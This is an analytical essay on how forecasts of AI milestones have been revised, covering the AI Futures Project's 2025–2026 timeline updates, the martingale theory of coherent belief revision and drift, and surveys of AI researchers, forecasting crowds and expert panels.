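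In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its calculation. It reported that the new calculation put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the new one assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. This change was mainly structural and affected the part of the calculation where titotal had found a bug. The project also changed the milestone from the superhuman coder to the slightly less demanding Automated Coder. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the delay would be somewhat larger if both calculations used the same milestone.

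The forecasters' own medians moved less than the calculation did. In April 2025, the old calculation gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he published 2030 because he expected the calculation to contain undiscovered mistakes. When the project replaced it, his median for the automation of coding moved back about two years, to early 2032 (the project's later figure; its December account had mid-2032). His published median had in effect already allowed for errors in the model, so he had to revise it less.

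The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast for autonomous AI coding had moved back about three years, from 2027 to the 2030s. It was comparing the most likely year in one forecast with the central estimate in another. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

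To correct such misunderstandings, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their successive estimates in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), which showed gradual shifts. The project's website also began to show results from Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead of Lifland's. Their medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart, so a returning visitor could have seen the date jump forward even though neither had changed his mind.

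### April 2026: four reasons that overlap

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The structure and the milestone stayed the same. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons:

- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon series.
- It added results for the newly tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
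- Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only the second reason is purely new data about AI progress. The first is a change in how progress is measured. The third is a change to a parameter, but the project justified it partly by the new version of METR's series and the newly tested systems, so it overlaps with the first two. The fourth is a judgement about what the milestone requires. It may well be right, but an impressive AI system doesn't obviously show that a future one would need less to reach the milestone.

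The last two reasons are specific enough to analyze with the four-run comparison, using the extrapolation formula from the previous section. The longest 80% time horizon METR had measured by then was 1.5 hours, and a year of work is about 2,000 hours.

| | Three years of work required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 66 months | 57 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 48 months | 42 months |

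Together the changes shorten the wait by 24 months. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, the faster doubling time accounts for about 17 of these months and the lower requirement for 7 or 8. These figures are a rough guide, because Kokotajlo's actual forecast includes accelerating growth and therefore gives shorter waits and a smaller total change. But they suggest that most of his revision came from the doubling time, the parameter for which METR's data provide direct evidence. Lifland, who did not report lowering his requirement, revised his forecast by a similar amount.

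The project also mentioned evidence from outside the calculation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respect still expected automated AI research sooner than the project did. The forecasters gave these predictions only a little weight. They counted them at all because, if nobody at the companies had expected the Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

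People can also revise their forecasts without new data or a new calculation. A commenter on the forum copy of the AI Futures Project's April update described his estimates from memory, then checked them and found he had described them wrongly. He attributed the mismatch mostly to thinking more carefully about what his views should be, which had made his timelines slightly longer, and added that they weren't very stable on reflection. A difference of a few months between two forecasts by the same person may reflect only this kind of reconsideration.

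### August 2026: the uplift model

Time horizons had a serious weakness as a basis for these forecasts, since nobody knew which horizon the Automated Coder required. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other ways of estimating when it will arrive. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially from near zero is uplift minus 1, or the gain. In its simplest version, the method has three inputs:

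waiting time = doubling time of the gain × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the date in May 2028 if the count starts in mid-August 2026.

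Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose average estimate of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters did not expect this pace to last, because the model Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both had a sense that the true figure was longer.

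The employees were probably exaggerating, but the estimated doubling time could still be right. If they always reported twice the true gain, the true gain still grew twelvefold. The doubling time would be wrong if they exaggerated more over time, which could easily happen at a company whose staff were increasingly excited about their own product.

The waits below show how much each input matters.

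| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Required uplift | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The 32 in the second row is the median from the project's full calculation, and Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly too high. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so with this method it matters less that no one knows what the Automated Coder needs. But present uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon. The 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's follow-up study of software developers, which METR believes understated the benefit of AI, and the 4 comes from Anthropic's survey. Moving from the lowest of these estimates to the highest changes the wait by 31 months. The forecasters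 have replaced uncertainty about what the Automated Coder needs with uncertainty about present uplift, which is probably an improvement, since companies could measure present uplift if they chose to.

The other new method uses revenue. The project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method extends this relationship to the revenue that a company with an Automated Coder might earn. Revenue is easy to measure but depends on much besides capability, such as how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they assumed a present rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

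Each forecaster then combined the three methods using weights chosen by judgement. This resembles Bayesian model averaging, except that the weights don't depend on how well each method predicted past data. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time, also allowed for errors that all three methods might share. With his inputs, the calculation gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and published 60% and 80%. Giving a 20% weight to an unknown alternative, with a 20% chance of the milestone by 2030 and 40% by 2035, would have given the same figures. Writing the adjustment this way lets a reader disagree with its size separately from the rest of the forecast.

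The August update also changed the question. The project's supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The forecasters admitted that they had hardly considered this, and that some of them had explicitly assumed no slowdown. From August, every forecast was conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible. That condition alone would bring the date forward for any forecaster who had not already been assuming it and had allowed for a slowdown.

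Other corrections pushed the dates later. The old code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research, but the forecasters had come to think that it was. Recent gains had therefore taken more underlying progress than the code assumed, so reaching the Automated Coder would take more as well. The project also began to simulate the time needed to train new AI systems, which slowed the progress it forecast after coding is automated, and it published charts of that effect with the inputs held fixed. Overall, the project said, its timelines had become slightly shorter. As in the invented example with four runs, a small net change can hide large changes that cancel, and the project did not publish the separate effects of most of the August changes.

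### Three methods, one forecaster

Kokotajlo was surprised that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue "gave basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. How much more confidence it justifies depends on whether one method could have been wrong without the others being wrong too.

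Suppose each of the three methods has a typical error of 24 months. If the errors are independent, averaging the three estimates reduces the typical error to about 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, meaning that the methods tend to err in the same direction, averaging reduces it only to about 22 months.

A high correlation is likely because all three methods rely on the same forecast of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Each method estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires, and the forecast turns that requirement into a date. If it has effective compute growing too fast, all three dates will be too early.

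Kokotajlo also chose most of the inputs, and several required judgement across a wide range of possible values. Someone who has thought about AI timelines for years and already expects a date around 2028 may find the inputs that lead to it the most natural, even without calculating the result. The forecasters acknowledged in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They said they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift method before he set his inputs for it. They disclosed more than most forecasters do, but their inputs may still be biased.

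A better test would give each method to a different person, who would set the inputs without knowing the others' choices or the project's published date. Even then, outside agreement can be less independent than it looks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a forecast of when AI research will be almost fully automated. That forecast used a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's own calculation, so a similar date would add little independent evidence.

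### November 2026: when the forecasting model is surprised

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They wrote the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and warned that it might contain errors.

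The headline milestone changed again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder than the Automated Coder because research also involves deciding what is worth trying. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

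The forecasters' August calculation had not predicted anything like METR's result. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 or more in November. The forecasters first updated within the existing model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI to have been multiplying progress by only 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because AI's effect was growing less steeply in the futures that fit both figures than in most of those that fit only the November figure.

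Filtering is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule, but it has two weaknesses here. It took METR's rough estimate at face value, whereas a Kalman filter would have moved only part of the way towards it. The surviving futures also come from the far edge of what the forecasting model allowed, where its creators had least reason to check whether it behaved sensibly.

A surprise that large should also reduce confidence in the forecasting model itself. Suppose someone had given the model a weight of 90% in August and reserved 10% for unknown alternatives, under which an effect of 1.7 or more had a 40% chance. If the effect really is that large, the weight on the alternatives rises to 53%. METR's measurement is uncertain, so the true shift should be smaller, but still too large to ignore.

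The forecasters did look elsewhere. Alongside the filtered simulations they used several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered simulations | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the gain from AI per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | late 2027 |
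| Trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

A toy model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone are enough for runaway growth. Several of the simple methods leave out the further speed-up that automation would bring, which would make their dates too late. The employees' estimates may be inflated, which would make the last date too early.

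The table has three of the four runs needed to compare two forecasting models on two sets of data. With the old model and the old data, from August, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028. With the new data, the same model gives February 2027, nearly two years earlier. Replacing that model with the simple calculation based on research taste makes the date five to seven months later. The table lacks a run of the simple calculation on the August data, so nobody can tell how much of the total change depends on the choice of forecasting model. The methods are also not independent, because most of them rely on information from inside one company.

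In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster internal progress for months, and asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, part of the November revision was a late response to old evidence, and attributing all of it to METR's report would overstate what the report added. The forecasters could fairly reply that company claims deserve less trust than an outside investigation, but they had already used Anthropic's employee survey in August. Naam's figures on real work, published later in November, also support a smaller revision.

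Lifland and his colleagues then tried to find out why their August forecast was wrong. They considered different parameters and model structures, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Strong conclusions were hard to reach because several inputs, such as how quickly research taste improves with effective compute, are difficult to observe directly, so different combinations of errors could explain the same wrong forecast.

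### An older forecast whose error is easier to find

In her 2020 biological anchors forecast, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She first estimated how much computation the training would require, using six comparisons from biology. One of the lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She weighted each comparison, then forecast how quickly hardware would get cheaper, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. Her median date was around 2050.

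Two years later, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and listed her reasons. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which changed the question. She also gave more weight to the comparisons that need less computing, and cited surprisingly fast advances in AI. A reader who saw only the two dates would have attributed the whole ten-year shift to progress in AI.

The blogger Scott Alexander later concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast's general approach had held up well. He attributed its late date to particular inputs, above all the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement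 by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

Cotra's forecast was an average over several hypotheses, and she gave some weight to the possibility that all six comparisons were too low. Neither precaution helped, because the error was in the growth rates, which affected every comparison in the same direction. Averaging over several forecasting models gives little protection against a mistake in an input they all use.

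People could locate this error because they can measure algorithmic progress and spending separately each year, before transformative AI arrives. They can put the measured rates into Cotra's calculation and see how far the date moves. The AI Futures Project could more easily explain its own surprises if companies published similar measurements of coding uplift and research taste. But Cotra's estimates of how much computing transformative AI requires are still untested, and if they turn out to be far too high or too low, the date will be wrong even with corrected growth rates.

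## Drift: when successive forecasts move the same way

Cotra's revision brought her median date forward by ten years, and most repeated forecasts of advanced AI have also moved earlier. Movement of successive forecasts in one direction is called drift. One criticism is that forecasters who drift should have noticed the pattern and moved the whole distance at once. Probability theory supports part of this criticism, but only for certain kinds of forecast.

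### Why a coherent forecast has no expected drift

In the auditing example, the forecaster started 2026 at 30% and was about to hear the result of a small trial. The forecaster gave the auditors a 32% chance of passing, which would raise the forecast to about 56%, and a 68% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 18%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts average exactly 30%.

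This is true of any evidence. If A is the milestone and e stands for each result the forecaster might see, the law of total probability gives

P(A) = Σ P(e) × P(A | e)

P(A | e) is the probability the forecaster will hold after seeing e, so the right-hand side is the average of all the forecasts the forecaster might hold next. That average equals today's forecast. A coherent forecaster's probabilities for a fixed event therefore form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value.

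The forecaster can still expect the next revision to go in a particular direction. Here the forecast was more likely to fall than to rise, but a fall would have been smaller than a rise.

The martingale property also limits how often large moves can happen. If a forecast is now 30%, the chance that it ever reaches 60% can be at most 50%, and the chance that it ever reaches 90% can be at most one in three. If either chance were higher, the possible later forecasts would average more than 30%.

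The proof applies to a forecaster who will revise by Bayes' rule and whose forecasts all concern one fixed event, such as a milestone being reached by 31 December 2028. It does not apply when the question or the forecasting model changes.

### How far a forecast should move in total

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the martingale property to work out how much a forecast should move before the answer is known. They measure movement by the squared change in the probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecast goes from p to p′, a little algebra gives

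(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The forecaster already knows p, and p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Expected movement in any period therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once everyone knows whether the event happened, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total movement equals the initial value of p(1 − p).

For a forecast that starts at 30%, this total is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A move of ten percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01, so a forecaster who always moves in ten-point steps should expect to make 21 moves. A forecaster who learns nothing until the question resolves moves only once. That move adds 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the expected total is again 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

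A LessWrong discussion, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, applies this to AI catastrophe. Someone who starts at 50% and always moves in one-point steps should expect to make 2,500 of them, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. One reply describes a forecaster who also starts at 50% but thinks the catastrophe would come without warning at a random moment in those ten years. This forecast would fall by less than a fifth of a point each week and would make a large move only if the catastrophe happened. Both forecasters are coherent, because the rule fixes the average total movement but not how it divides into steps.

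### Testing for predictable revisions

If a series of forecasts moves much too far, that is evidence that the forecasts are not coherent. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecast starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Their formula puts the corresponding limit for a 30% start at about 2.5, or roughly 250 ten-point moves. They say these limits are cautious, and estimate that the true limit for a 50% start is closer to 1.3. Few published forecasts of AI milestones have been revised enough to approach even that limit.

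A single series can't fail for moving too little. If the auditing milestone isn't reached and there is no other news, the forecast falls from 30% to zero over three years in steps of less than one percentage point. Its total movement is about 0.0025, roughly 1% of the expected 0.21, yet a coherent forecaster would expect this outcome 70% of the time.

The test becomes more useful with many forecasts. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement on average. Overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence produces too much movement, while underreacting produces too little. But the test mainly detects forecasts that keep returning towards 50%, and Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular answer.

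A more direct test for drift is whether one revision predicts the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions, and compares this to efficient financial markets, where past price changes should not predict future ones. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had just revised upward tended to do so again.

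Forecasts can drift when forecasters spread out their response to news. Suppose new evidence justifies going from 30% to 60%, but a cautious forecaster goes up by ten points in each of three successive quarters. Anyone who knew the forecaster's habits could predict the second and third revisions from the first. In this case the drift is a mistake, and the forecaster should have gone to 60% at once.

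Nordhaus could detect the pattern because economic forecasters publish often. A correlation of 0.5 between successive revisions becomes hard to attribute to chance only after about sixteen pairs, or roughly four years of quarterly updates. Most AI forecasts have far fewer revisions. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would go the same way about 6% of the time. Among thirty forecasters with unrelated evidence, one or two would therefore show such a run by chance, and readers are more likely to hear about those forecasters.

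A long run in one direction can even be the most likely outcome for a coherent forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning a little. If he starts at 50%, half the time the forecast rises every day until he wins, and otherwise it rises until he makes a gaffe and then drops to zero.

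### Why median dates recede

The martingale property applies to probabilities of fixed events, but forecasters often publish median dates instead, and these do drift predictably. With a known constant hazard rate, the auditing forecaster's median on 1 January 2026 was in late 2031, nearly six years away. Each year that passes without the milestone moves the median one year later, so if 2026 passes without it, the median will be in late 2032, again nearly six years away.

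The mean date also moves a year later for each year without the event, but it is still a martingale. It starts 8.4 years away. By the end of 2026, there is an 88.8% chance that it will have moved one year later, and an 11.2% chance that the milestone will have arrived, on average about eight years before the original mean. Weighted by probability, these changes cancel out. The changes in the median don't cancel, because an arrival in 2026 would be only about five years before the original median. The forecaster should therefore expect the median to move about 0.3 years later over the year.

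A forecast that puts a milestone "six years away" year after year can still be sound. If the forecaster is unsure of the hazard rate, the median date should move later by more than a year for each year that passes without the milestone.

If a forecaster learns only that an event hasn't happened yet, every quantile of the forecast date either stays where it is or moves later. So when a median moves earlier, for example from 2059 to 2047, the reason must be other evidence, a different forecasting model, a different question or a different group of forecasters.

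Augenblick and Rabin also show that movements alone can't prove a series of expected values incoherent. A mean date that swings between 2030 and 2060 could be coherent if the forecaster thinks the event might be thousands of years away, since a small change in the probability of such a distant date moves the mean a lot. For a coherent forecaster, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance, so a reader needs to know how widely the forecaster's probability is spread to judge the movements. It is simpler if each forecast gives the probability that the milestone will be reached by the same date.

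### Expecting to become more worried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the martingale property to his own fears in 2023. He had noticed that people become more worried about AI each time an impressive new system appears, even when they had expected it. He argued that people who can foresee that a future system will frighten them should already be nearly as worried as they will be then.

Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably become more worried, but only from 42% to 50%. Carlsmith suspects that many people don't imagine the frightening case vividly enough. They might predict that a scary smart GPT-6 would put their probability at 20%,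 which implies 18% today, and then find themselves at 50% when they actually see it.

A general rule makes this mistake easy to detect. Evidence that a forecaster expected with probability q can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/q, because

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) ≤ P(A) / P(E)

If a forecaster gives a "scary smart" GPT-6 an 80% chance of arriving, its arrival can raise an 18% estimate to 22.5% at most. A forecaster who jumps to 50% must have learned something more or got the earlier estimate wrong.

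Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that AI systems advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. Together these estimates imply a risk of about 8% if such systems were built by 2070. But when he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be considerably more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

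He allows that worry should sometimes rise predictably. In an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that, if there is one, it will be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They will probably learn within a mile that there is a waterfall, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably safe should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches, and less worried once it has arrived without disaster.

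The argument depends on whether the future worry will be a better judgement than the present one. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for people who are afraid of flying. They know they will feel in greater danger on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash beforehand. His argument therefore works better for fear that responds to evidence than for fear that comes from how vivid the danger seems, and people may struggle to tell which they will feel. He also warns against keeping an old number for the sake of consistency. Someone who finds that their earlier estimate was far too low should correct it.

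*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on LessWrong, responds to the advice that people whose worry keeps rising should jump straight to the end of the trend. Its example is a person who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a way to make it safe is found first. In the example, the catastrophe would come in ten years, and each year has a 6.7% chance of producing a solution. The probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and rises to 54% after one year without a solution, 71% after five and 93% after nine. Extrapolating the first few years' rise to 100% would be a mistake, because a solution could still be found and would reduce the probability to zero.

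According to the post, moving all the way makes sense for someone whose doubts rested on one specific obstacle that has since disappeared. A commenter adds that drift can also mean a person has already moved too far, because they counted the same evidence again each time another acquaintance announced a change of mind. The remedy then is to move partway back.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest public series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It separately asks when machines could fully automate every occupation. The dates for the first question, and the latest date for the second, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian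 business news site Portfolio. The other two dates for the second question come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 2098 |

The median wait for the first milestone fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 are how much earlier the forecast date became. Question wording probably didn't cause the shift, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) both repeated almost all the 2016 questions exactly. Other researchers ran a survey in 2019 that changed many of the questions and the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so its results don't belong in the series.

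The first two surveys invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the latest drew on six conferences and journals. A fair comparison would use only authors from the two original conferences in every survey. For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received replies from about 10% and analysed 1,580 of those replies. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts recruits from. If their staff expect advanced AI sooner than other researchers do, opinion changed more than the surveys show.

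The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecast dates for both milestones also moved earlier in both later surveys, which would be unlikely if opinions had stayed the same. Researchers most likely changed their minds, although a broader sample may account for some of the 2023 shift. We can't tell from the series whether any individual revised coherently, because each survey had a new group of respondents.

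The gap between the two columns is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. No one has explained the gap. It shrank from 105 years in 2022 to 56 in the latest survey, but it is still almost three times the total shift in the first column since 2016.

The surveys also ask about the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift among those in the middle can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion changed.

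Who answers matters even more for this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The study attributes the difference mainly to the kind of people who attend such an event, but also to the added word "unimpeded" to describe AI's development, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and the gap of at least two years between the surveys. Plotting the two results in sequence would suggest a dramatic loss of confidence, even if nobody had changed their mind.

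### Crowds and panels

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can forecast when AI will meet a published list of criteria and revise the forecast at any time. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates there shifted from about 50 years away to about five, measured from 2025, even for a version of the question that requires robotic skills. Metaculus opened in 2015, so the passage of time can explain at most ten of those 45 years. Because the criteria are fixed, the shift also can't come from people changing what they mean by "AGI". But the crowd changes as people join and leave, and news about AI may attract newcomers who already expect AGI soon. Metaculus could measure changes of belief by comparing successive forecasts from people who took part throughout.

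Survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build forecasting models all see the same new AI systems and can read each other's forecasts, so their methods are no more independent than the AI Futures Project's three. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The direction isn't universal either, since the AI Futures Project's medians moved later in 2025 before moving earlier in 2026.

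The Forecasting Research Institute has the best evidence of changed belief, because it asked the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked panelists how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 one of the century (electricity), and level 9 one of the millennium (agriculture). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The general public's mean rose by only 0.07.

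Neither a new sample nor new wording can explain these changes. They were modest, and individuals moved in both directions. About 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. Some of this movement is probably because people answer hard questions inconsistently when asked twice, an effect that mostly cancels out in the average.

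For a coherent panelist, the expected level in a fixed year is a martingale, so it should not rise on average over all the ways the nine months could have gone. But all 264 panelists lived through the same nine months. If AI progress in that period was faster than they had expected, nearly all of them had reason to raise their forecasts, so the size of the panel does little to show whether they were biased beforehand. A test for bias would need many such periods, including some with disappointing news.

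The superforecasters started lower and ended much closer to the experts. They may have reacted more strongly to the same news or taken the experts' published answers into account. The second explanation would make the two groups' agreement in 2026 less informative than it looks.

The Institute's three-scenario question, also asked in the first wave, would be much harder to use for measuring drift. Panelists predicted whether their colleagues would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. Panelists who expected less had no option that matched their view, and a list that starts so high may have made fast progress seem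 more normal.

One of the report's authors replied that "best match" lets panelists choose "slow" if they expect even less progress, that the scenarios describe what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, and that a survey can't offer endless options. The author also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Reading "best match" this way means the options cover every case, but the examples may still have affected people's answers. The disagreement about what AI can already do also makes drift harder to interpret. If more panelists chose "rapid" in a later survey, they might expect faster progress or be more impressed by existing AI systems. They might also only have changed their minds about how their colleagues would vote.

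Even the answer format can shift estimates enough to hide a real change. In a 2023 survey by the Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given example odds, such as those of being struck by lightning.

### One person's public statements

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved his public estimates for AGI earlier several times in less than a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) collects the statements. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, possibly sooner. By October he had shortened an earlier estimate of three to five years to two to three, and told an interviewer, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

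Because these statements come from one person, a changing sample can't explain the shift. The middle of his range moved from about mid-2033 to early 2029, roughly four years earlier in ten months. But he attached no probabilities to the ranges. He might use "could" for his median or only for a date he takes seriously, and his usage may differ between interviews. The May statement hardly differs from the December one, since five years from December 2025 is the end of 2030. The range also narrowed from five years to one, which would require a lot of new evidence if he meant both ranges to cover the same probability.

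Tom's Guide connects his growing confidence to progress in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also reports that he acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His statements may therefore reflect both what he believes and how he wants listeners to respond. They are good evidence that he now expects AGI sooner than he did in 2025, but a poor guide to how far his forecast has moved.

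If Hassabis expects to keep "updating nearer" on average, the martingale property implies that he should already assign a higher probability to AGI by, say, the end of 2028. If he was only describing his past revisions, he may have been coherent throughout. Asking him for that probability today and again in a year would allow a comparison that his changing ranges don't.

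## Will the safeguard arrive before the danger?

When forecasts of dangerous capabilities move earlier, a safeguard can lose much of its value even though its own forecast stays the same. At the start of 2026, the auditing forecaster gave a 30% chance that blind audits would succeed by the end of 2028. At a constant hazard rate, that implies about a 21% chance by the end of 2027. Suppose society needs the audits for a kind of AI system that the forecaster expected at the start of 2029, and new evidence moves that date to the end of 2027. The forecast for the end of 2028 is still 30%, but the chance that the audits will succeed in time has fallen to about 21%.

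### The probability that the safeguard comes first

A forecaster can capture this loss by estimating the probability that a safeguard milestone arrives before the hazard milestone it is meant to guard against. If the two dates are independent, the forecaster takes each future month, multiplies the probability that the safeguard arrives in that month by the probability that the danger has not arrived by then, and adds up the results. With constant hazard rates, the sum simplifies to

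P(safeguard first) = D / (S + D)

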